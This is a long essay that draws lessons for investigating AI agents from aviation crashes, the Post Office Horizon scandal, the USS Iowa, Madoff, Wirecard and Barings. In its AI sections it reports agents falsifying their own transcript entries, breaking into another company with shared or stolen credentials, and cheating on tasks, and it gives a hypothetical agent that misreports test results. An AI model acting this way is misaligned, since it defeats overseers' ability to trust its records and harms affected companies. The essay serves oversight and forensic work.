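The evidence was far more complete when an Airbus A320 flew into the French Alps on 24 March 2015 with 150 people on board. The voice recorder was found the same day. BEA soon suspected a deliberate act and passed its evidence to the judicial authorities, as European rules require. In this case, it also chose to continue its own safety investigation.

The captain left the cockpit at 9:30. About half a minute later, the altitude setting on the autopilot went from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value available. The aircraft began a steady descent with its engines at idle. The co-pilot did not answer the controllers or the people knocking on the cockpit door. Towards the end, someone was hitting the door violently. The data recorder showed no fault that could have contributed to the crash.

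Someone changed the target speed repeatedly during the descent, finally to the highest value the crew could select, and only the co-pilot was in the cockpit. This is evidence against an obvious alternative to a deliberate act, that he had collapsed. The voice recorder also picked up one person's breathing on both pilots' channels until seven seconds before the impact. BEA attributed it to the co-pilot because it continued while the captain was talking and disappeared while the co-pilot was eating. The breathing shows only that he was alive, since an unconscious man breathes too.

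The evidence about the door is less direct. Cabin crew had an emergency code that would open it unless the pilot inside blocked the request. BEA flew a similar aircraft to record the sounds of its switches, but could not identify the lock switch on the accident recording. It based its conclusion that the co-pilot had kept the door locked mainly on the fact that the door stayed shut despite everything happening outside.

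The data recorder also held data from that morning's outbound flight. The captain had left the cockpit for about four and a half minutes while the aircraft was descending on the controllers' instructions. During his absence, the altitude setting dropped to 100 feet for three seconds. Later, it was at 100 feet for most of a period of nearly two minutes. It settled at 25,000 feet just before someone buzzed to enter the cockpit. The autopilot was in a mode in which these changes did not affect the flight path, so nobody noticed. The aircraft was transmitting the setting to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

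BEA wrote that these actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". The caution is appropriate, because if the second flight had landed safely, the settings would have looked like a bored pilot playing with a knob. They became significant because the same pilot chose the same extreme value about two hours later, again as soon as he was alone.

Waiting to be alone is weak evidence, because pilots leave the cockpit on many flights, but it does recur. Sixteen months earlier, a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot received three settings for a descent to the ground. The cockpit recording from that flight also contains knocking and calls from people trying to get in.

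Investigators came closest to finding a motive in the medical records. The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009 and became ill again in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The co-pilot did not give the airline all his sick notes, and toxicologists found antidepressants and a sleeping drug in his remains. The experts BEA consulted could not make a definite diagnosis, partly because his relatives and private doctors declined to be interviewed. BEA was confident that he had intentionally flown the aircraft into the mountain, but much less confident about his state of mind.

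### China Eastern 5735 and Air India 171

The same order of reasoning is a useful check on two later crashes that much of the public has already decided about.

In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived from cruising altitude in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Two months later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that American officials believed, on a preliminary assessment, that someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into the dive. China's investigators had not published a final report by the third anniversary in March 2025, and their earlier updates named no cause. An anonymous account of a preliminary assessment is not an official finding, and it doesn't show which faults anyone tested for.

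Air India 171, a Boeing 787, crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people in the aircraft and on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's investigators wrote that both fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position about a second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The report did not identify the speakers, establish who or what had moved the switches, or state a cause.

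On EgyptAir 990, as on the Air India flight, the fuel levers were between the two pilots, but the NTSB had much more evidence than the movement of the levers. Without comparable evidence, the Air India recording is consistent with a deliberate act, a mistake or a fault, and is not enough to justify treating the captain or the first officer as guilty.

### What the method would need from an AI developer

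Investigators can often easily tell whether an AI agent took a particular action. If the transcript is genuine, they start with roughly what the NTSB had established by the end of its EgyptAir 990 investigation, which found who moved the controls but not why. They still have to find out whether the agent knew the act was unwanted or made a mistake.

Elimination is less useful for explaining what an AI model did. Engineers can list the ways an aircraft's elevator might fail because people designed every part of it, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI model, and a misunderstanding leaves no broken part to find. An investigator can exclude faults in the tools, the permissions and the instructions the agent received if she has the exact versions that were in use, much as the NTSB needed a real 767. The same materials would let her re-run the event. But "no fault found" should count for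 less than in aviation, because the most likely fault is inside the model and she has no standard way of looking for it.

The most important requirement is a recorder that the agent cannot switch off or edit. Pilots can cut power to theirs because they may need to isolate a circuit that is on fire, and SilkAir 185 shows how this can hinder an inquiry. An AI agent has no comparable need to control its own logs. Everything it writes passes through servers run by the developer or a cloud company, either of which can copy it to a separate system that the agent has no permission to access. With such a copy, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have found the falsified entries by comparing the two versions line by line.

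Developers also need records kept by parties outside the agent's environment, such as the company whose systems it reached, as an equivalent of ground radar. When logging stops, something other than the agent should record the time and the reason. Otherwise an ordinary outage and a deliberate one will look the same, as they did to the Indonesian investigators.

Finally, they would have to keep the records of uneventful runs. The settings from the first Germanwings flight survived because the plane's data recorder held at least 25 hours. If it had kept only the flight that crashed, investigators would have lost their best evidence of preparation. An agent's earlier attempts at something harmful may look as trivial as those settings when they happen.

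## What happens when a machine fault is mistaken for a crime?

Innocent people can go to prison, and the fault goes unfixed. The NTSB blamed EgyptAir's relief first officer only after testing the mechanical failures that might have moved the elevators. The British Post Office secured hundreds of convictions without any comparable test of its accounting software. The US Navy did run tests before it accused a dead sailor of killing 46 shipmates in an explosion, but the tests failed to reveal one way the explosion could have been an accident.

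### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Post Office branches began using Horizon, a till and accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run most branches under contract. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count fell below Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay it.

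A shortfall only shows that two numbers differ. Someone may have stolen cash, a clerk may have given a customer too much change, or Horizon's figure may be wrong. The Post Office rarely took the last possibility seriously.

The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists Horizon's known bugs and the years in which each occurred. One came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where an operator was transferring £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. The screen did not clear after she recorded the transfer, so she pressed Enter again, and each press recorded another £8,000. After four entries Horizon had recorded £32,000 for a transfer of £8,000, so it showed a shortfall of £24,000 although no money was missing. Fujitsu then searched five years of records and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches. Staff had corrected nearly all of them one at a time, but nobody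 had fixed the cause.

A subpostmaster who could not explain a shortfall still had to accept the figures before the branch could move on to the next accounting period. Many paid the shortfall from their savings. Others could not pay, so they declared cash they didn't have and hoped the error would correct itself. Such a false declaration can be the crime of false accounting. When auditors arrived, they would find that the subpostmaster had concealed a loss, which looked very much like the behaviour of a thief, even though the loss might never have happened.

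Josephine Hamilton ran the village Post Office branch at South Warnborough in Hampshire. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office* (2021) says that the Post Office's investigator reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. Pleas like hers made Horizon look more reliable than it was.

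### The presumption that computers work

English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected a document's accuracy, before a court could admit the computer document as evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces this rule, section 69 of a 1984 act. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

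An older rule then applied. Without evidence to the contrary, courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", and the Law Commission, whose wording is quoted in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, counted computers as mechanical instruments. As the lawyer David Allen Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023), a court would accept a shortfall shown on the computer as evidence of a real one unless the defendant could show that the computer was faulty.

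The rule suits a weighing scale much better than it suits software. A scale that sticks will probably give wrong readings all day, but a program can process millions of payments correctly and fail only when a user presses a key at the wrong moment. A duplicate transfer can go unnoticed until it surfaces weeks later as missing cash, although the Law Commission had reasoned that most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from wrong data that someone had typed in.

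In theory a defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the software might have malfunctioned, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it had worked. But most of the evidence of malfunctions was in Fujitsu's log of known errors and its engineers' fault reports. Defendants did not have these records, and many did not know they existed.

Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, stood trial for theft in October 2010. Her defence argued that Horizon might have caused the shortfall and repeatedly asked for more of its data. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when central records showed a discrepancy. They warned in the meeting notes that the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data, but Misra's lawyers never saw the notes. The bug was in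 a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, so it did not explain her shortfall, but it would have damaged the prosecution's claim that the system was reliable. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Fujitsu's engineers could also change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office publicly denied this for years and conceded the full extent only when subpostmasters sued. In the older version of Horizon, some of these changes looked as if someone in the branch had made them. This undermined the case against a subpostmaster even if the arithmetic was right, because the record could not show who had made an entry.

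Lawyers disagree about how much to blame the presumption. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, argues that making evidence admissible is not the same as proving it accurate, and asks why defence lawyers did not challenge it. This is a fair point, and keeping section 69 might not have saved many defendants. Fujitsu's witnesses kept using almost the same wording after its repeal, stating that the system had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the data. A certificate is of little use if its author is repeating a formula and the defence cannot see the fault reports. The presumption probably did the most harm by giving the Post Office so little reason to look for faults.

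### The judgments, the inquiry and the law today

The subpostmasters' civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, had 555 claimants. In December 2019 the High Court (2019) found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 successor was better but still had significant bugs. Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence that at least 12 separate bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

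In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon and had failed to investigate or disclose them. The court said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating an unreliable figure as a certain loss. It upheld the other three convictions because there was other evidence in those cases and they had not depended on Horizon's data.

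The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions for theft, false accounting and similar offences as a group, if the person had worked in a branch that used Horizon at the time. It covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own act. Ministers accepted that the law would probably clear some people who had stolen. This was the right choice given how long individual appeals were taking, but it means that the Post Office's method convicted innocent people and probably also led to some thieves being cleared.

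Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* described the inquiry as still under way in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September. The government has also ordered an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

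In March 2026 Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the first case involving Capture, one of those earlier programs, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. He complained that the Post Office was still arguing "that the computer cannot be wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

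Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 and suggested limiting any change to material that software generates, such as accounts or fraud alerts. The change would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The limit is practical because computer evidence appears in huge numbers of routine cases, but excluding breathalyser readings is odd because software calculates them too.

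In the March debate Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after discussions with the minister, who, according to Lord Arbuthnot, seemed determined to deal with the problem through court rules instead. Arbuthnot also read out comparisons the minister had sent him with other countries, including Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. Better rules would help, but Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone accused because of a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system.

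### The USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors during an exercise near Puerto Rico. The crew had been loading the centre gun, which fired shells 16 inches across. A powered arm called a rammer pushed the shell and then bags of propellant into the barrel, and the propellant ignited before the crew could close the breech.

In September the Navy announced that the explosion was most probably the deliberate act of Clayton Hartwig, the sailor in charge of that gun, who died in the blast. The Navy had tested possible accidental causes and ruled them out. Its investigators first suspected an electronic detonator, and when laboratory work did not support that, they proposed a chemical one. They pointed to traces of unusual material on the shell and relied on a psychological profile in which the FBI concluded that Hartwig had killed himself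 and made it look like an accident.

Congress was not convinced, and a House committee asked a group of psychologists to review the profile. Most of them rejected the FBI's conclusion. The Senate brought in the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, to repeat the technical work. Sandia's scientists found the supposedly suspicious chemicals in other battleship guns too. Seawater and cleaning fluids could account for the chemicals, so their presence was not evidence of a detonator.

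Sandia also found that the rammer had pushed the bags roughly two feet too far into the barrel. Its smaller-scale experiments suggested that pushing them in too far and too fast could crush loose propellant pellets at the end of a bag and ignite the black powder beside them. In May 1990, at Sandia's request, the Navy tested this at full scale by repeatedly dropping a weight on a stack of bags, and the stack exploded on the eighteenth drop.

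This removed the main support for the accusation, the claim that no accident could have happened, but it did not prove that the Iowa explosion was an accident. Navy engineers disputed how closely the test matched conditions inside the gun, and nobody established why the rammer had gone too far. In October 1991 the head of the Navy, Admiral Frank Kelso, said the cause remained unknown and expressed regret to Hartwig's family.

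### Why the accusations lasted

Both organisations treated reliability as already established. The Post Office pointed to the thousands of branches that used Horizon without complaint, which is weak evidence against a rare bug. The Navy had done much more testing, but it had not tried the combination of speed, distance and loose pellets that Sandia identified. When investigators suspect a person because they have ruled out the machine faults they know of, a fault they missed can lead them to accuse an innocent person, and they may believe they have been thorough.

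They also made poor use of comparisons. Many subpostmasters later testified that helpline staff or auditors had told them nobody else was having this problem. A loss at one branch makes its subpostmaster an obvious suspect, but when hundreds of unconnected people report the same inexplicable losses after getting the same software, investigators have reason to suspect the software too. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009 and that a group of them organised that September. Even then, the Post Office counted the pattern against the accused. After Misra's conviction, one of its lawyers wrote that he hoped the case would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". The Navy had only one explosion to study, but it could have checked sooner whether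 the same residue turned up in other guns.

After that, the accused had to prove a negative. A subpostmaster could not show that the missing cash had never existed, and Hartwig could not answer the FBI's account of his state of mind. Weak evidence about character became more persuasive because the technical question seemed settled. Hartwig's letters and friendships would have meant very little if the Navy had known that the rammer might have set off the propellant.

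### When a fault in an AI system looks like scheming

Investigators could easily mistake a machine fault for misconduct by an AI agent. Suppose an agent reports that its code passed every test, but the log contains no tests. The agent may have lied, or the logging software may have lost the entries, or a tool may have returned an old result that the agent reported in good faith.

A logging fault could produce entries like the falsified ones in the Hugging Face transcripts, because software that records many processes at once can attach one command's output to another. A fault is a poor explanation for those entries, since agents discussed the tampering in their chains of thought. Without such reasoning, an investigator would need to check whether the same mismatch appears in ordinary runs where the agent had nothing to gain, as a logging fault usually should. The comparison has to include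 runs of similar length and load, because a bug may appear only when hundreds of agents are working at once.

The case of the subpostmasters who declared cash they did not have is a warning against reading too much into false reports. If an agent's tool is broken and the software around it accepts only a report of success, the agent may claim to have finished. That claim is false, and developers should train agents not to make it, but it is poor evidence of a larger plan. Researchers have traced some alarming AI behaviour to confusing instructions by changing the situation and running it again. The Post Office could have done the same with Horizon.

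Investigators should also ask who else could have produced the entry. The High Court had to consider this once it knew about Fujitsu's remote access. The question is more pressing when agents share login credentials, as many did in the Hugging Face attack. An action under one agent's account may be the work of another agent or an employee.

### When a deliberate act looks like a fault

A developer that has learned only the lesson of Horizon may make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate act as a fault. When agents caused an outage shortly before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly repaired the infrastructure, whatever its staff thought of the agents' motives. The next batch of agents was soon exchanging messages again.

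A fault does not rule out a deliberate act. Anthropic's configuration error explains how Claude Mythos 5 could reach the internet, but not why the model used stolen credentials once it got there. The impossible tasks in OpenAI's test help explain why its agents looked for ways to cheat, but they don't fully explain why the agents broke into another company, since most people given an impossible assignment don't resort to that.

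AI developers have a commercial reason to blame a glitch, much as the Post Office preferred to blame theft, because each explanation protects the product. Presuming that the agent is innocent would therefore be as unhelpful as presuming that the logs are accurate. Investigators should have to support either conclusion with evidence that could have contradicted it. If a supposed bug never recurs under the conditions that should trigger it, the glitch explanation is much weaker.

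Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they must convict or acquit, and a wrongful conviction does serious harm. An AI developer can leave the cause undetermined and still withdraw a model's access to the systems it damaged. When the propellant exploded in the 1990 test, the Navy similarly suspended firing of its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation, more than a year before it withdrew its accusation against Hartwig.

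## Can records be trusted when the suspect wrote them?

Records written by a suspect can be trusted only as far as someone outside the suspect's control can confirm them. The Post Office's false shortfalls were accidents, and nobody had worked to make them convincing. Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York employed people to make its false records convincing, and those records got past several official examinations even though the trades had never happened.

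Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid departing customers with other customers' money. He claimed to be buying shares in large American companies and limiting the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

### How Madoff's firm recorded trades that never happened

The fullest description of the method is in the *Complaint* (2009) that the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), filed against two of Madoff's programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez. The complaint contained only allegations, but a jury convicted both men in 2014.

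Madoff's firm also had a genuine share-trading business. That business used a computer called House 5, which compared the firm's records with data from outside organisations. The investment customers' accounts were on a separate computer, House 17, which had no working programs for carrying out trades.

To invent a trade, Madoff's staff looked back at past share prices and chose good ones, often near the lows. They put a "basket" of purchases at those prices into a file, and House 17 divided the basket among thousands of accounts and printed the confirmations. Some weeks later, they invented the sale in the same way. Because they chose the prices afterwards, they could easily report steady profits.

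Customers saw only their own statements, but auditors and regulators might ask for more, so O'Hara and Perez wrote "special" programs that split each basket into many smaller trades and gave each one a random time, size and trading partner. Madoff worried that an examiner would notice a pattern, so some of the programs checked that the results were random enough. An examiner who searched these records for suspicious patterns would have been repeating a search that the programmers had already done.

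The firm also forged records from an outside source, the Depository Trust Company (DTC). The DTC is the central depository for American securities, and its records show what each member firm holds. The programmers added the imaginary holdings to the firm's genuine DTC data and produced a report that looked almost identical to a real one. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Director Of Operations For Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, Daniel Bonventre*, Bonventre helped create these counterfeits, which showed billions of dollars in securities that did not exist.

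Some of the forgery was less sophisticated. Carrier Management (2013) reports the trial testimony of Frank DiPascali, who ran much of the scheme from day to day. He said that while an auditor waited for a report that was still hot from the printer, his colleagues tossed it around to make it look worn, then put it in a refrigerator.

### The check that nobody finished

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) could have told the SEC what Madoff really held. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports a comparison that its consultants made after the scheme collapsed, using holdings of 14 large American stocks on 26 January 2005. Madoff's paperwork for a single client, the Fairfield fund, showed 35,682,300 shares, but DTC's records showed only 90,200 for his entire firm, and most of those probably belonged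 to its genuine trading business.

The consultants also compared trading volumes for another client, Kingate. Its trades should have been a fraction of the firm's total, but on every day and for every stock they checked, its statements showed at least twice as much trading as Madoff's whole firm had reported to NASDAQ. In one case they showed 12 times as much.

The SEC had come close to making such a check several times, as its inspector general told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). He found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, one of which called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

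| When | Outside source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2003 | NASD, a regulator of securities firms | Drafted a request for trading data and never sent it |
| 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said cleared trades for his brokers in London | Asked about trades, learned of no recent activity, and did not follow up |
| Investigation begun in 2006 | NASD | Asked about options on a particular date, learned that there were none, and took no further steps |
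| Same investigation | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

The reasons were mostly mundane. Staff thought the NASD data would take too long to review. Barclays had replied that a British affiliate did business with a Madoff company, but the examiners later testified that they never saw the reply, and nobody contacted the affiliate. When examiners found contradictions, they generally asked Madoff about them and accepted his answers, even implausible ones.

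Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number in 2006 and expected the agency to check it, but nobody called DTC. According to the ABA Journal, he later recalled thinking, "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over."

One could object that the consultants knew what they were looking for, and that Madoff had an excuse. The SEC alleged that he told regulators he traded through foreign dealers but told a European accounting firm that he traded in America, so that each would be less likely to contact the supposed trading partners. DTC's figures would not have included shares held abroad, and the consultants conceded that examiners would probably have needed European records too. But few people traded these stocks in Europe before the American markets opened, so the gap would have given examiners a strong reason to ask questions. When an excuse names another outside party, investigators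 can also check with that party.

The SEC's unfinished examinations also did harm. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about them, and that some investors were reassured. Several private firms did better than the SEC, even though they could not compel anyone to produce records. They stayed away from Madoff partly because they saw no sign of anyone on the other side of his enormous options trades.

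### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can go wrong even when the auditor has confirmations. Wirecard said that partner companies processed card payments for it in places where it had no licence, mostly in Asia, and that its share of the money went into escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money for others. The accounts were supposedly at a bank in Singapore and, from late 2019, at two banks in the Philippines.

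The trustee gave Wirecard a way to influence what the auditor saw. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that the auditor, EY, had for about three years failed to get account information directly from the Singapore bank. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, which were only as reliable as the people who supplied them.

In October 2019, after the newspaper published allegations about the partner business, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it lacked the evidence to verify the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 or about a billion euros in escrow. Six days before the report came out, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. A failure to verify is easy to present as a clean result, but it usually means the important question is still open.

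That June, the two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands, said Wirecard was not their client and the documents showing its money were false. EY refused to approve the accounts. Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

### What auditors now have to do

ISA 505, the international auditing standard on external confirmations, requires auditors to control the whole exchange. They decide what to ask and whom, check the address, send the request, and receive the reply directly. If managers refuse to let them contact someone, the auditors must ask why and consider whether the refusal points to fraud. ISA 505 was already in force during the Wirecard audits, so a missing rule did not cause the collapse.

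ISA 505 mostly governs how auditors use confirmations and does not require one for every bank balance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a stricter standard for cash, AS 2310. The current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. When a third party holds a company's cash, the auditor must either get confirmation from that party or look directly at the records it keeps. Here too, the auditor must send the confirmation request and receive the reply.

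An investigator who checks records directly with a third party can still receive a forged reply if the suspect supplied the address. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, rented a post office box and printed its address on forged bank statements as the bank's. When the broker's regulator mailed confirmation requests there, he filled in the false balance and mailed them back. The fraud was exposed in 2012, after the regulator moved to electronic confirmations, and roughly $200 million of customers' money was missing.

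An auditor's request can also reach the right address but be answered by someone dishonest. Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the Wirecard documents. Even an honest employee may agree with whatever figure the auditor has typed in without checking it. Auditors can reduce this risk by leaving the figure blank, but they then get fewer replies because the form takes more work to fill in.

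### Sorting AI evidence by who could have written it

Someone investigating an AI agent should likewise find out who could have written or changed each record. The table starts with the records that deserve the least trust.

| Record | Who can usually write to it | How it tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | The agent | Seldom does, because people keep it as the result of the work |
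| Files in the agent's workspace | The agent, plus any other agents or staff with access | Someone deletes the workspace, or later work overwrites the files |
| Tool logs | The software that runs the tools, and the agent if it has permission | Nobody switched logging on, or the system deletes old entries |
| Records at an outside service | The service, though the agent adds entries by using it | The service deletes them on its own schedule |

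How much a record can be trusted depends more on who could edit it than on where it was stored. Agents falsified entries in their own transcripts in July 2026, so a transcript that an agent can edit deserves no more trust than a file in its workspace. Agents could also run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so an investigator would have to establish which logs there the agents could not have altered before treating those logs as independent.

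She also has to work quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how soon it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory go first, and the system may overwrite them while it is still handling a request. The assembled context, meaning all the input the model had when it responded, goes next, followed by messages to and from tools while they are in transit and the working memory of the host computer. The server's logs, the document stores that the model searches, and saved records of the agent's actions last longer. The trained model and its training data last longest. The paper advises investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if longer-lasting evidence would be more informative.

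This advice makes sense for evidence that decays by itself, but an agent that is still running can delete a file that would otherwise have lasted for months. In 2006, according to the SEC, O'Hara and Perez tried to delete 218 of their 225 special programs but left copies on the monthly backup tapes. An investigator can't count on such carelessness, so she should stop the agent from changing records before she does much else, preferably without shutting it down, since a shutdown could erase its working memory.

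Dehghantanha and Homayoun discuss adversaries who suppress traces, but neither their list of causes nor the one from Ezell and colleagues includes a model that conceals its own acts.

How much an investigator can find out also depends on her access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three levels.

- With white-box access, she has the model itself and its training data. She can compare the model with a known good copy, examine its internal activity, and try to trace the behaviour to particular training examples.
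- With grey-box access, she has the logs, instructions and tool records of a system built on someone else's model. She can reconstruct the sequence of events and rerun the parts she controls.
- With black-box access, she has only what went in and what came out. She can probe the model's behaviour or build a substitute to study, but her conclusions about causes will be weak.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial assistant steers customers towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The financial firm can rule out a corrupted document as the cause, but can't look inside the model. The regulator can show only that the harmful behaviour was systematic, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. They therefore want developers to provide a verifiable, time-stamped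 record of which version produced which behaviour. They present their procedure as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

More access to the model does not make the records more trustworthy. An investigator with the complete model may still be reading a results file that the agent made up. A regulator with only black-box access and one genuine log from an outside company may know better what the agent did, though she will have much more trouble explaining why. An outsider who gets the logs only from the developer is in the same position as the SEC in 1992, when it accepted DTC's records from Madoff instead of getting them from DTC.

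### Did the agent run its tests?

Suppose a company asks an agent to change its online checkout and run all 240 tests before finishing. The agent reports that it ran them after its last edit and that they all passed. Two days later, the checkout is charging customers twice.

The summary is the claim being checked, so it can't count as evidence for itself. A file in the workspace lists 240 passes, but the agent could have written it. The tool log has an entry for the test command, but the company kept that log in a folder the agent could edit. However, 12 of the tests send a trial payment to an outside payment company, which keeps its own log. The agent's account can send trial payments but cannot change or delete that log.

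The investigator writes to the payment company at the address in the signed contract, because the agent could have edited the one in the project's settings. She asks the company to send a list of every trial payment from the account that day directly to her, without mentioning how many she expects. She also runs the tests herself on a saved copy of the code and checks that 12 payments appear in the log. Otherwise, a missing payment might mean only that the tests used a simulated payment system.

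Another outside service, which stores the company's code, received the agent's final version at 14:05. If the payment log shows 12 trial payments at 14:10, the tests probably ran after the last edit. Those payments don't show that all 240 tests passed, because the other 228 left no outside record. If the only payments came at 13:20, the agent had tested an earlier version, and its report was wrong, but perhaps only through carelessness. If there were no payments all day, the agent did not run the full set of tests, whatever the file lists.

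Even then, the agent may not have lied, because the testing tool could have returned the previous day's results. To find out, she needs to see what the model received from the tool. The company that provides the model may have a copy that this agent could not edit. If the copy contains 240 passes, the fault is probably in the tool. If it contains no test results, the agent made them up. But this record is the assembled context, which is one of the first to disappear. If the provider deletes its copies after 30 days, she has 28 days left to ask for it.

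## Could one person, or one model, have done it alone?

One person can often do it alone if they also control the record of what they did. Nick Leeson had that control at Barings, a London merchant bank, and the losses he hid destroyed it in 1995. Banks guard against this by dividing sensitive work between people who can check each other. A company can divide work between AI agents in the same way, but it gets much less protection if the agents are copies of one model.

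### How Leeson hid his losses

In 1992 Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' futures business in Singapore. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Barings authorised him to exploit small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Japan by buying on one and selling on the other. Each purchase was supposed to have a matching sale, so the bank expected to risk very little. But Leeson also made huge unmatched bets on Japanese share prices and interest rates, and he lost money almost from the first day.

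*Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the official inquiry at length, describes how Leeson hid his losses. In July 1992 the Singapore office opened account 88888, nominally for trades with unresolved errors. Leeson had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London. He then traded between 88888 and the accounts London could see, and told his staff to change the recorded prices so that the visible accounts showed profits while 88888 absorbed the losses.

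| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million |
| 1995, up to the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million |

A bank's settlement staff, or back office, confirm trades with the other party, arrange payment and enter the results in the books. They are well placed to catch a trader who misreports his prices, but in Singapore the back office worked for Leeson.

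In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson's double role was "an excessive concentration of powers". They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank. Simon Jones, a regional manager, told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but Leeson kept them all. The Independent reports that the auditors also worried about losing Leeson to a competitor and recognised that the back office lacked experienced senior staff. Senior managers thought there was too little work in Singapore for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

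The official British account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the losses came to £827 million (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing Leeson's remaining positions. Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million.

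The inquiry could not determine whether Leeson had acted alone, because legal obstacles kept some of the Singapore documents from the investigators and Leeson declined to cooperate. He certainly used other people: the consultant changed the reports and the clerks changed the prices. But they could have done so without understanding why, because Leeson was the general manager and had asked them to. Counting the people who took part is therefore a poor way to tell whether a control worked. Investigators should ask whether any of them had enough authority and information to refuse.

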